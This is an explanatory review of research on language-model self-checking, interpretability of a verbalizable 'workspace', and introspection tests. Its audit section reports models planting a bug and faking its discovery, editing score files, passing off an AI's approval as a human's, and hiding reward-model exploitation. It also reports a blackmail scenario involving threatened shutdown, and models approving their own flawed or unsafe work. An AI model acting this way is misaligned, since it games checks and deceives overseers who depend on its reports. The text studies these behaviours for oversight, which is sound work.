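Gemma has no part built for monitoring, so detecting some errors does not require one. This ability might develop partly because recognizing a fact is easier than recalling it. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, tested this by teaching invented facts to eight models from four families. One was that a substance called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. The training text only stated the facts, with no questions about them.

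In every family, the models learned to confirm the facts and reject false versions before they could produce the answers. Further training on unrelated facts damaged recall more than recognition. Gemma may likewise recognize that an answer is wrong when it sees it next to the question, even if it could not recall the right one. But Gemma's developers had also trained it to follow instructions, and that training may have included practice at checking answers.

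A model that checks answers by recognition may well approve an outdated one. When Davidson and colleagues retrained the models on a changed fact, the models gave the new answer but confirmed both the new and the old one.

Kumaran and colleagues call Gemma's evaluation "second-order" in Fleming and Daw's sense, meaning that it draws on a signal partly independent of the one that produced the answer. Their best evidence comes from the wrong answers. For these, the probability Gemma had given to the answer's tokens predicted its verdict no better than chance (AUROC 0.48), but its stated confidence did predict the verdict (AUROC 0.74). Something other than the original probabilities must therefore have influenced the verdict.

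They also argue that a system with only the original signal could never flag its answer as wrong, because it has already chosen the most probable one. As explained earlier, this argument does not hold for questions with many possible answers. Picking the most probable token at each step also does not always produce the most probable complete answer.

It is more doubtful whether the evaluation is about Gemma's own processing. Gemma gave its verdict after reading the answer as text in a new prompt, without the hidden states from its first attempt. It judged wrong answers written by GPT-4o in a similar way. A probe trained on Gemma's verdicts about its own answers also predicted its verdicts on these, with an AUROC of 0.84 for the easier ones. The evaluation can fairly be called "second-order" because it is separate from the first answer and can overrule it, but the term would be misleading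 if it suggested that Gemma was observing how it had arrived at that answer.

### Self-verification as a confidence score

A system can use a self-check to decide which answers to withhold, without trying to improve them. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) tested this with five small models on multiple-choice questions. After choosing an answer, the model received a prompt asking whether that answer was correct. The self-verification score was the probability the model gave to "True" as opposed to "False".

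An extra check is worth running only if it beats scores that are already available. Phalod compared it with the probability of the chosen answer, calculated either as an average per token or as a total for the whole answer. The AUROCs included:

| Model and test | Average per token | Total | Self-verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, school science | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Qwen 7B, TruthfulQA | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
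| TinyLlama 1.1B, TruthfulQA | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B, TruthfulQA | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.49 |

Qwen 7B got 40 percent of the science questions wrong. Answering only the half that its self-check rated highest cut its error rate to 12 percent. On TruthfulQA, the same policy left an error rate of 35 percent, while selecting by total probability left 26 percent. The comparison is not exact, because the self-check judged only the answers with the highest average probability, and total probability is sometimes highest for a different answer.

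TinyLlama's score of 0.36 is worse than chance, meaning it tended to rate its wrong answers higher than its right ones. A model that has learned one of the misconceptions in TruthfulQA may repeat it when answering and then rate it as correct when checking. Small changes in wording also mattered more on this test. Rephrasing the request as an audit raised a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model's AUROC from 0.55 to 0.62.

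Phalod required an immediate verdict, which may explain the DeepSeek model's poor results, since its developers had trained it on long chains of reasoning. The model also answered only 28 percent of the science questions correctly, so the test provides little evidence of how well reasoning models check themselves when they can reason before giving a verdict.

### From asking for corrections to training them

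Researchers had little success at first when they simply asked models to reconsider their answers. In 2023 Jie Huang and colleagues found that language models often failed to correct their reasoning without outside feedback and sometimes made it worse. Some earlier studies that reported success had used the correct answers during revision, and a real user would not have those. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) describes a 2024 survey by Ryo Kamoi and colleagues that found no successful correction based on a prompted model's own feedback, except in tasks especially suited to it. Stav and Kumaran's measurements show that newer models can improve their answers this way, although the gains still depend heavily on the task.

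Some of the early failures occurred because models didn't start checking. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) placed the same mistake, such as giving 3 as the answer to 1 + 1, either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply. A model would correct the user's mistake but end its turn without comment when the mistake was in its own reply. Across 14 models without reasoning training, accuracy was on average 64.5 percent lower, in relative terms, when the mistake was in the model's reply.

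Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed 89 percent of this gap, so the models could correct these mistakes but usually didn't. Tsui traces the problem to training examples, which mostly show polished answers and rarely show anyone noticing a mistake. Training one model on 5,306 examples that included corrections reduced the gap by 76 percent.

Planted mistakes exaggerate the problem, because they are often errors the model would not have made. Tsui took mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them to the models as a user's. The models corrected only 4 to 11 percent, so they could not fix most of these errors even when the errors seemed to be someone else's.

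Developers train reasoning models with reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers, or on reasoning written by models trained that way. The models write long chains of reasoning in which they often question earlier steps. Qwen3-14B can run with this reasoning on or off. In Tsui's tests with errors planted in its reply, its accuracy was 12 percent with reasoning off and 84 percent with it on. Adding "Wait" with reasoning off raised accuracy to 87 percent.

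Recovering from a planted error is different from overturning an answer the model reached itself. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined 3,427 mathematics solutions from each of eight reasoning models, comparing the first possible final answer in each solution with later ones. More than 90 percent of the later passages confirmed the answer already reached, and mostly less than 2 percent changed a wrong answer to a right one. The reasoning after the first answer used 17 to 48 percent of the tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

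Even so, training on solutions with more of this checking helped. Kang and colleagues trained two ordinary models on solutions that stopped after either the first or the sixth time they reached an answer, keeping the total amount of text the same. The longer solutions improved final accuracy by about 4 points. Nearly all of that gain came from better first answers, and later corrections added only 0.3 points.

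Checking may still be useful despite this result, because the study counted everything before the first possible answer as ordinary reasoning. A model that caught a wrong step halfway through and then reached the right answer would be counted as correct on its first try. Reasoning training may have moved much of the correction to before the first answer, leaving mostly the errors that are hardest for the model to detect.

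### Rewarding an accurate self-assessment

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) rewarded self-checking directly, whereas a reward for correct answers trains it only indirectly. They wanted a model to write mathematical proofs in ordinary language, where a correct final answer does not guarantee valid reasoning. Before this training, when a model had to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when a separate verifier easily found flaws.

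Shao and colleagues first trained the verifier on proofs that mathematicians had scored as 0, 0.5 or 1. A verifier could earn full marks by giving a flawed proof the right score for an imaginary reason, so they trained another model, a "meta-verifier", to check whether the reported flaws existed. They then trained the proof-writing model to produce a proof followed by an assessment of it. Its reward was

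0.76 × (quality of the proof) + 0.24 × (accuracy of the score) × (quality of the assessment).

If the written assessment is otherwise good, the reward for a fully correct or fatally flawed proof is:

| Proof | Model scores it as correct | Model scores it as flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| Flawed | 0.00 | 0.24 |

The model always earns more reward for admitting a flaw than for hiding it, and still more for fixing the flaw before finishing. The monitor is the same network that writes the proofs, and it learned to assess them from a separate verifier's judgments.

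After training, the model's proofs improved when it repeatedly revised them in response to its own assessments. When it used its own scores to choose the best of 32 proofs, its choices were better than average. However, the model had been trained to score well with the same verifier that measured these improvements, which could inflate the results.

The competition results are stronger evidence because human experts graded them. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90. It did so by writing many proofs, checking each one 64 times and revising the best over up to 16 rounds. The results show that a trained self-checker can guide a very large search, but not how much of the benefit came from better checking and how much from more attempts.

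Using the model's current judgments as the reward is riskier, because the model can increase its reward by grading more leniently. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) found that when one model both answered instructions and graded the answers during training, the grades became too lenient unless the researchers added explicit measures to stabilize them.

### Leniency toward one's own work

Models can be lenient with their own work even when they gain nothing from it. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models rate the same work in different settings. In one test, GPT-5 wrote fixes for real software problems and then rated whether they were correct, with the projects' test suites as the standard for correctness. When GPT-5 saw a fix in a new conversation, its ratings separated working fixes from failed ones with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC fell to 0.89 when it rated the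 fix in the same reply that contained it, and to 0.92 when it rated the fix in its next turn.

Most of the damage came from higher ratings for incorrect fixes. In another test, models were five times as likely to approve code with a security flaw when they had just written the code themselves. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated leaking a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation, but 0 after it had leaked the document.

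The bias appeared when the work was in the model's own part of the conversation, especially if the model had actually produced it. Telling a model that it had written the work made little difference. Moving the work to a new conversation largely avoided the bias, but allowing more reasoning did not reliably help. Developers could easily miss the bias because they often test monitors on work from other sources. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's fixes as if they were its own, its AUROC was still 0.99.

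Kumaran and colleagues found what looks like the same leniency in Gemma, but their choice of questions could also explain the result. They gave Gemma its own answers and wrong answers written by GPT-4o, all labeled "the candidate's answer". Gemma approved 59 percent of its own wrong answers, 31 percent of GPT-4o's plausible ones and 2 percent of unrelated ones. However, Gemma's own wrong answers came only from questions it had failed, while GPT-4o's covered all the questions, most of which Gemma could answer. A wrong answer is much easier to reject when one knows the right one. A fair test would compare the two sets only on questions that Gemma got wrong.

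### Checks by other models and by software

A model that checks its answer in a new conversation is no longer influenced by having just produced it, but it still has the same gaps in its knowledge. A different model may have different gaps. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that models gained little from verifying their own solutions and usually gained more from a verifier in another model family. The gain was smaller when the verifier's own solutions were more similar to the original model's. Stronger models tended to be worse at checking themselves but better at checking models from other families.

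Fleming and Daw's model would predict this, since a second signal helps less when it shares errors with the first. Other models are not fully independent, though: Ashuach and colleagues' experiment found high agreement between models. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) raises the same concern about training a model on the majority vote among its own answers. The method can work when errors are spread across different wrong answers, but it should fail on widely held misconceptions, because the wrong answer wins the vote.

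Running a program or using a proof checker avoids this problem, because the result doesn't depend on a language model's judgment. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) likewise found that correction using outside resources gave steadier improvements than correction by the model alone. If a test is perfectly reliable, the system can keep every answer that passes and retry only the failures, which fixes some wrong answers without replacing any correct ones.

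External tests can miss errors. Code can pass every test and still fail on a case the tests don't cover, and a proof checker can't check whether a formal statement captures the intended problem. External tests also only detect errors, so the model must still find a better answer.

Self-checking often works best on problems where a simple program could check the answers instead. Stav and colleagues found the largest gains on logic formulas, where a short program could check any proposed solution perfectly with almost no computation. Trivia questions have no such test, and proofs in ordinary language would first need to be translated into a formal language. Without such a test for proofs, Shao and colleagues started with mathematicians' scores and gradually automated the labeling. To label a new proof, they ran the verifier many times and used further checks to confirm any flaws it reported.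 In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human scoring entirely, and its labels agreed well with experts' judgments in spot checks.

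## A workspace that forms inside trained language models

Gemma 3 27B developed a signal about its own wrong answers without anyone designing it. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic describe a broader structure that also forms in training. It is a small set of internal representations that a model can put into words, reason with and pass on to many other processes, and they compare it to a global workspace. Such a structure could carry information about an error to the parts of the model that choose its next words.

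### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues wanted to find the representations that a model is ready to put into words, even if it isn't about to do so. Their method, the Jacobian lens, estimates how a small change in a hidden state affects what the model may say later. For each layer, they calculated how strongly each number in the hidden state influences each number in the final layer, at the same token and at all later ones. They then averaged these effects over 1,000 short texts:

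*J*(*l*) = average of ∂*h*(final, *t*′) / ∂*h*(*l*, *t*)

Here *h*(*l*, *t*) is the hidden state at layer *l* and token *t*, and *t*′ is the same token or a later one. The result is one table of numbers per layer. For a model the size of Gemma 3 27B, each table would have 5,376 rows and 5,376 columns.

To read a hidden state, the researchers multiply it by this table and then treat the result as if it had come from the final layer:

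word scores = softmax(*W* · norm(*J*(*l*) · *h*(*l*, *t*)))

*W* is the model's own matrix for scoring words, "norm" rescales the numbers, and "softmax" turns the scores into probabilities. The highest-scoring words are the ones that the hidden state generally makes the model more likely to output.

Averaging over many texts isolates a hidden state's general tendency to raise the chance of a word. In a single text, the state may raise that chance for reasons peculiar to the text, but most of these effects cancel out in the average. The logit lens, an older method, applies *W* directly to the hidden state. It often works in later layers but gives mostly noise in earlier ones.

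For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model used in most of the experiments, answers "8" when asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the question nor the answer.

Each word in the vocabulary has its own direction in the hidden state. The J-space is the set of states that can be made by adding together a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. It accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in the model's hidden states. Meaningful content appears in the J-space about a third of the way through the layers, and in the last few layers it mostly represents the next word.

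### What the model can and can't report

A readout from the lens, like a successful probe, doesn't prove that the model uses the information. Gurnee and colleagues tested whether it does by swapping one word's direction for another's and leaving the rest of the hidden state unchanged. When they replaced "spider" with "ant", the model answered "6", the number of legs an ant has. Across 50 questions with an unstated middle step, such swaps produced the answer that fit the new word 70 percent of the time.

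In another experiment, Sonnet 4.5 read a passage in Spanish and the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French":

| Task | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
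| Does the passage switch languages partway through? | Yes | Yes |

The pattern was similar across eight passages. For the last task, the researchers had inserted a French sentence into the Spanish text, and the model still detected it after the swap. This suggests that a model can detect some anomalies without relying on the J-space, much as people correct some mistakes unconsciously, although the swap changed only one piece of content.

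Most of what a model represents about a concept is not available for report. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. They split its representation of each item into a part inside the J-space, which carried 6 to 7 percent of the variation, and the remainder. When they replaced the J-space part with another item's, that item was among the model's five most likely answers in 59 percent of trials. Replacing the remainder instead had this effect in 5 percent of trials, and in none when the researchers stopped the new item from re-entering the J-space in later layers.

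Whether information enters the J-space also depends on the task. Language models keep track of line length when they write text that wraps at a fixed width. While Sonnet 4.5 continued such a text, the character count was absent from the J-space, and trying to change it there didn't affect where the lines broke. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, the count appeared there. Swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties then changed one answer from 46 to 65.

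A model can therefore act on information that is not in its J-space, and a question can bring that information into the J-space. An overseer who reads only the J-space may miss information the model is using.

Intermediate results seem easier to report than the method that produced them. When Claude Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing any steps, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 in successively later layers. But Dehaene and Naccache point to earlier Anthropic research in which a model's description of how it had added two numbers had little to do with the method it had used.

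### Removing the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues also removed the ten most active J-space directions at every token, except those for words the model was likely to say next. The model still wrote fluent text, classified sentiment, answered multiple-choice questions and found answers in a passage about as well as before. Its accuracy on questions with an unstated middle step fell to nearly zero under the heaviest version of the removal. Its performance at summarizing, translating and recalling trivia fell well below that of Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model.

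Performance on math problems dropped much less when the model could write out its reasoning. The researchers suggest that written steps replace some of the processing that would otherwise happen in the J-space. A reasoning model may likewise be able to check its work in writing and rely less on an internal workspace.

None of the 14 tasks in this comparison required the model to judge its own answer. Adding Kumaran and colleagues' trivia test would measure that ability. If removing the J-space impaired the model's recall but not its ability to judge its own answers, error detection would not depend on the workspace.

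### Capacity and broadcasting

About 25 J-space directions are typically active at one token, but many of them are closely related. When Sonnet 4.5 read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words were present at a time across all the workspace layers, and one or two in any single layer. When the words belonged to one category, such as animals, the J-space soon held nearly all 80 words in the set, including animals the model had not read yet. These words disappeared from the J-space within a few words of the list changing to another category.

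Some kinds of content compete for the J-space more than others. The model could hold two concepts in mind while copying an unrelated sentence, and both appeared at the same token about as often as expected by chance. A concept and the answer to a silent calculation appeared together only 9 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent expected by chance, and the answer appeared in 72 percent of trials instead of 95 percent. If monitoring also needs the J-space, a model may monitor itself least well when a task requires the most silent reasoning, though nobody has tested this.

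Gurnee and colleagues measured broadcasting by calculating how strongly the next layer amplifies different directions. In the workspace layers, it amplified J-space directions up to about ten times as much as random ones. Attention heads move information between tokens, and the researchers also identified the 1 percent of heads that best relay J-space content.

Switching these heads off changed the model's most likely next word at only 5 percent of tokens, compared with 2 percent for randomly chosen heads. But the share of trials in which the model could report a concept that researchers had inserted into its hidden states fell from 54 to 9 percent. Ordinary writing and reports about internal states depend on partly different mechanisms, so a model may write well without being good at reporting on itself.

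### Signs of self-monitoring after post-training

Developers first train a language model to predict text, which produces a base model, and then train it further to act as an assistant, a stage called post-training. The base model already has a J-space. Gurnee and colleagues looked for signs that post-training also teaches the model to monitor its own conduct.

The researchers found the first sign in role-play. When the post-trained model played a character such as a cynic or a demon, "fictional" and "disclaimer" often appeared in the J-space at the start of its turn. The words did not appear when it answered as Claude, and neither ranked highly in the base model on the same conversations.

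The second involved preferences. The researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as better animal welfare and cheaper food, then made it begin a reply by choosing the option it had rejected. The word "BUT" appeared strongly in the J-space immediately afterward, but the model still argued for the rejected option in 88 percent of cases and ended its turn in 11 percent. It never argued for its original choice.

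The third sign is the "damn" mentioned at the start. The model had to copy a sentence while not thinking about something, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. In a matched condition, it had to think about the same thing. Across 40 concepts, the results were:

| Instruction and model | Forbidden or requested concept in the J-space | Word beginning with "fail" | "Damn" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think about it, either model | Nearly always | 0% | 0% |
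| Don't think about it, base model | Nearly always | 17% | 30% |
| Don't think about it, post-trained model | Nearly always | 93% | 82% |

Post-training clearly made these words more common, but they may be a response to the instruction rather than to the failure. Finding out would require comparing failed attempts with successful ones, but the model almost never succeeded.

Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that the failure causes the words to appear, and they call their interpretation speculative. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, goes further, saying that Claude "seems to notice when its control fails".

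The lens also shows a simpler kind of self-tracking. When the model held citrus fruits in mind while copying a sentence, "thinking" and "imagery" appeared along with "orange". When it counted to five, "halfway" and "done" appeared. They describe the activity and its progress, but not whether the model is doing it correctly.

### What audits found

Anthropic has used the lens to look for behavior that a model's output does not reveal. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, it tested the model in scenarios where the model might behave badly. In one, the model failed to find a bug in some software, then decided to plant one and claim to have found it. The word "panic" appeared in the J-space as the model switched to this plan, and "fake" appeared before it had written anything that suggested deception.

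In another scenario, the model had to improve a system's performance score but edited the file of scores instead. "Manipulation" appeared in the J-space as the model typed the false numbers. In a third scenario, the model had a second AI agent approve its action, then presented the approval as a human's. The J-space contained "fake" and "fraud" as the model wrote the message, and "unsafe" as it acted.

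The lens can also reveal a goal that researchers deliberately trained into a model. One such model had learned to exploit the biases of the system that scored its answers and to hide this. "Reward" and "bias" appeared in its J-space even when a user asked for 17 times 23. Neither word appeared in the J-space of an ordinary version of the model, and the logit lens didn't show them in the altered one.

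These readouts are lists of words with no grammar, so a reader can tell only from the surrounding text whether a word refers to the model's own conduct or someone else's. In the Opus 4.6 audit, "fake" referred to the model's own fabrication. In a different test, it referred to search results an auditor had made up, and in another, to the test scenario itself.

In all these cases, the people reading the lens were the ones who benefited. The lens worked as an outside monitor. The planted bug and false scores show that a model can represent its own conduct as fake or manipulative and continue it anyway.

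### Do the signals correct anything?

None of these experiments shows a self-monitoring signal causing a model to correct an error. "BUT" did not make the model change course. In the thought-suppression test, the model copied every sentence perfectly, so its output contained nothing to correct. A correction would have meant the forbidden concept fading after "damn" appeared, but Gurnee and colleagues don't report whether it faded.

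In a control condition of the preference experiment, the researchers made the model begin with a factual error, such as the wrong capital city. The model defended the error only 3 percent of the time and otherwise corrected itself or ended its turn. Words such as "false" and "although" were common in the J-space just before it did so, but the researchers did not test whether removing these words would stop the corrections. The words also appeared in the base model, so post-training did not create them.

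The clearest causal evidence concerns preventing mistakes. Sonnet 4.5 read a description that implied something without naming it, such as a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. It then had to name either the country described or a different one. Removing "France" from the early workspace layers barely affected the model's ability to name France when asked for the country described, but made it about five times as likely to say "France" when asked for a different one. Removing another country caused a much smaller increase.

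This shows that the model uses the J-space to hold back a readily available answer. It does this with a representation of what to avoid, not a judgment that it has made an error. The brain recordings described by Charles and co-workers suggest that people similarly need a representation of the required response before they can detect a wrong one.

What the J-space contains about a situation can also affect how a model behaves. In one test, Sonnet 4.5 worked as an email assistant and learned that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. It never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, and its J-space contained "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers removed these and related words from the J-space, the model wrote that it was in a test in 3 percent of runs, down from 71 percent, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. Awareness of the test had apparently discouraged some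 blackmail, although the model still refused in most runs, citing ethical reasons.

Counterfactual reflection training teaches a model to state its principles if someone interrupts it. The training improves honesty by adding ethical concepts to the J-space, rather than by teaching the model to respond to an error signal.

### Dehaene and Naccache's assessment

Anthropic invited several outside experts to respond to the study and published their replies as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the neuroscientific theory behind the study, conclude that the J-space meets their criterion of global availability (C1). For self-monitoring (C2), they find only "preliminary signatures". In their reading, the base model has a workspace but shows little sign of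 self-monitoring, which post-training adds. The two abilities would then have separate origins, which fits the earlier argument that a system can have a workspace without being able to detect errors.

They ask for tests of whether the J-space encodes the model's confidence, its errors and the limits of its knowledge. In one such test, researchers could give the model questions it sometimes gets wrong and measure how well words such as "wrong" in the J-space separate its errors from its correct answers. They would then remove those words and count how many errors the model still corrects. Removing the same number of unrelated words would show whether any drop in corrections was specific to the error signal. Researchers would have to keep words such as "wait" that the model writes when it corrects itself, since removing them might only stop it from announcing a correction.

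Dehaene and Naccache also doubt that the J-space works exactly like the human workspace. In the brain, information enters the workspace through "ignition", a sudden all-or-nothing amplification, and loops between brain areas then sustain it. A language model processes each token in a single pass from the first layer to the last, with no loops. A later layer can act on an error made in an earlier one but can't send the finding back, so any further checking has to happen at later tokens. The signal Kumaran and colleagues found in Gemma fits this pattern, since it appears just after the answer.

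In response to Dehaene and Naccache's first draft, Gurnee and colleagues added a test for an effect resembling ignition. They blended the model's input representations of two countries in varying proportions. Early layers reflected the blend, but from about a third of the way through the layers, the hidden states usually settled on one country or the other. Dehaene and Naccache consider this suggestive but think ignition still needs a full demonstration.

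About halfway through the layers, the J-space had mostly settled on one country, while the rest of the hidden state often had not. A monitor that read only the J-space could miss this uncertainty, but a verifier head that read the whole hidden state might detect it. Dehaene and colleagues had described a similar loss of uncertainty in human conscious perception.

### Does the lens find a workspace or just sayable words?

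The lens is designed to find representations that influence future words, so it would be unsurprising if the ones it found were reportable and influential. Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study possible consciousness in AI systems, raise this concern in their commentary. They accept that some of the model's representations have special access to reasoning and report. But these could be a mixed collection that reaches the rest of the network by many separate routes, with no shared mechanism to make them a workspace. They regard the capacity limits and the relaying attention heads as suggestive but not conclusive evidence of such a mechanism.

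The comparisons with content outside the J-space partly answer the objection. The lens's definition doesn't require sayable concepts to carry the hidden steps of reasoning. Gurnee and colleagues built representations of those steps without using the lens and split them into a J-space part and a larger remainder. Swapping the J-space part changed the model's answer in 61 percent of trials. Swapping the remainder changed it in 28 percent, and in only 6 percent when the researchers held the J-space fixed.

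The objection is more serious for self-monitoring. The lens has one direction per token in the vocabulary, so it represents "blackmail" only by the fragment "black" and can't identify a concept that has no single-token label. A graded sense that an answer is probably wrong may have no such label. Kumaran and colleagues found their signal in Gemma with a probe trained on the model's verdicts, and the lens might have missed it. Gurnee and colleagues have developed versions of the lens for longer words and phrases, but these take more work to build and have their own weaknesses. So if a J-space contains no error words, that doesn't show that the model has failed to register an error.

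### A test on an open model

Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability research at Google DeepMind, worked with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia to repeat some of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model with public weights. They built the lens from only 25 short texts. Experiments on translation and typos worked, and swapping J-space content had a weak effect on what the model reported. The poetry and arithmetic experiments failed. Nanda thinks this may be because the replication had mistakes or because the model is less capable.

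For questions with a hidden middle step, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the middle step, so the result did not show that Qwen was reasoning through that step. Nanda suspects the questions were too easy. The replication is evidence that a second family of models has a J-space, but Nanda does not report testing for "damn", "BUT" or the other signs of self-monitoring.

Nanda expects the lens to produce many false positives and to be more useful for suggesting explanations of a model's behavior than for confirming them. Nanda is also cautious about the blackmail result. Removing words such as "fake" might simply have made the model less likely to write that it was in a test, and what a model writes can affect what it does next. But the unaltered model did not resort to blackmail even in runs where it did not mention a test, which suggests that this is not the whole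 explanation.

The Qwen study also found a possible monitoring signal. Qwen's vocabulary includes single tokens for Chinese phrases such as "what does it mean", and these appeared in its J-space when it read puns, crossword clues and other ambiguous text. Steering the model away from these tokens made it less likely to recognize a pun or continue a poem in rhyme. For example, after the sentence "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", the steered model praised eggs as a healthy breakfast and missed the pun.

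This is closer than "damn" to a signal that helps a model do its task, because performance got worse when the researchers changed the signal. The evidence is still thin, since they used only two hand-picked prompts for each of three kinds of task, and removing the phrases' directions, rather than steering against them, had little effect. Strong steering can also damage a model's processing in other ways, even when its replies remain coherent.

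## Tests of whether self-reports depend on internal states

A language model trained on what people have written about their minds can give a fluent account of its own thoughts without drawing on its internal states. Developers also train models in how to talk about themselves, so a model's denials may be no more informative than its claims. Follow-up questions don't help, because the model can make up its answers to them in the same way.

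A model's correct answer about itself may come from a source other than its internal states. In *LLMs don't know who they are*, Variengien (2026) asked recent Claude and OpenAI models which model they were, without the system prompt (the background instructions that normally come with a chat). The models could identify their family but not their version or size. In an ordinary chat, the system prompt supplies this information, so a correct answer shows only that the model used the prompt.

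In 2025, Anthropic researcher Jack Lindsey devised a way to change a model's internal state and see whether its description of that state changes too, according to Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026).

### How concept injection works

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, calls the method concept injection. To find the vector for a concept such as bread, Lindsey gave the model the prompt "Tell me about bread" and recorded its hidden state just before it replied. Lindsey then subtracted the average hidden state for the same prompt with other words in place of "bread":

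vector(bread) = *h*(bread) − average *h*(other words)

The subtraction removes what the prompts have in common and leaves mostly what is specific to bread.

Next, Lindsey told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its mind and would do so on some trials. On those trials, the software added the vector to the hidden state at one layer, from just before the question to the end of the reply:

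new hidden state = old hidden state + strength × vector

The experiment injected a thought into the model on some trials and nothing on control trials. The model then had to report whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about. Because the prompt was the same in both cases, any consistent difference in the answers must come from the injection.

The order of the words in the reply also matters. A model injected with the bread vector might write "bread" and then infer the injection from that odd word in its own reply. Lindsey therefore counted a trial as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and then named the concept correctly.

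These rules follow from four criteria that Lindsey sets for introspection:

| Criterion | What it requires | A report that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The description is correct | Claiming knowledge the model lacks |
| Grounding | A different state would have led to a different description | "I am a transformer-based language model", learned in training |
| Internality | The model doesn't infer the state from its own output | Noticing an obsession by rereading several sentences about it |
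| Metacognitive representation | The model registers the state before describing it | Writing "I am thinking about" and then "love" because the injection favors that word |

Lindsey's experiments test the first three fairly directly, but the evidence for the fourth is indirect. A model that answers yes when asked about an injected thought has done more than say the word that the injection favors, so it has presumably detected something unusual.

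### What Claude could detect

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, succeeding on about 20 percent of trials at the most effective injection layer and strength. None of the publicly released Claude models reported an injected thought in 100 control trials, though this doesn't rule out a false-alarm rate of up to about 3 percent.

Detection also worked only under a narrow range of conditions. It worked best when the concept was injected about two thirds of the way through the model, and the best injection strength varied with the concept. Opus 4.1 was best at detecting abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal". When Lindsey injected random vectors instead of concepts, the model detected only 9 out of 100, even with a much stronger injection.

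The model also seems to need to know what to look for. When Lindsey left out the explanation and asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, the injection raised the share of yes answers from 20 to 42 percent, but only 2 of the 50 replies suggested that the model had noticed the injection. An overseer who doesn't know what has gone wrong can't tell the model what to look for.

Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to everyday error monitoring. Lindsey inserted an unrelated word, such as "bread", as Claude's reply and then asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude usually said it was an accident. If Lindsey also injected the vector for that word into the hidden states before the inserted word, Claude was more likely to say the word was intentional, and sometimes made up a reason. Injecting the vector after the inserted word had no such effect.

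Claude's answer therefore depends partly on a trace of what it had been about to say, which could help it recognize words it didn't choose. Its invented reasons resemble those given by people in the choice-blindness experiments, who explained choices they hadn't made. The layer that mattered most was earlier than the one for detecting injected thoughts, so the two abilities probably use different mechanisms.

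### How Gemma detects an injection

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied how models with public weights, mainly Gemma 3 27B, detect injected concepts. They injected 500 concepts and counted any report of an injected thought as a detection, even if the model named the wrong concept.

They suspected that safety training teaches models to deny having thoughts as well as to refuse harmful requests. To test this, they removed the "refusal direction", a direction in the hidden states that controls whether a model refuses:

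| Version of Gemma 3 27B | Reports an injection when there is one | Reports an injection when there is none |
|---|---|---|
| Before post-training | About 40% | 42.3% |
| After post-training | 10.8% | 0% |
| After post-training, refusal direction removed | 63.8% | 7.3% |

With a fairly weak injection, the share of trials in which Gemma both detected it and named the concept rose from 4.6 to 24.1 percent. At twice that strength, the ordinary model detected about 39 percent of injections.

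Removing the refusal direction may have made Gemma more likely to report a signal it already had, without improving the signal. In the standard psychological model of detection, a system says yes when a noisy signal exceeds a threshold. If unmodified Gemma's true false-alarm rate were about one in 1,000, lowering the threshold would be enough to produce the change in the table. This explanation fits Macar and colleagues' conclusion that models have more introspective ability than they normally show.

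The false alarms would be a problem in practice. About 90 percent of the altered model's reports would be correct if half of all trials contained an injection, but only 8 percent would be correct if one in 100 did.

Macar and colleagues got a larger improvement by training a single bias vector, a fixed list of numbers that the software adds to one layer's output at every token. They trained it on 400 concepts and tested it on 100 others. Detection rose by 75 percentage points, and detection with correct naming by 55, with no false alarms. A lower threshold for reporting a detection is unlikely to explain such a large gain by itself. Since the vector is tiny compared with the model, the model could probably already do most of the necessary processing. But they trained the vector on labeled examples of this task, so the result doesn't show that Gemma would also report other internal states.

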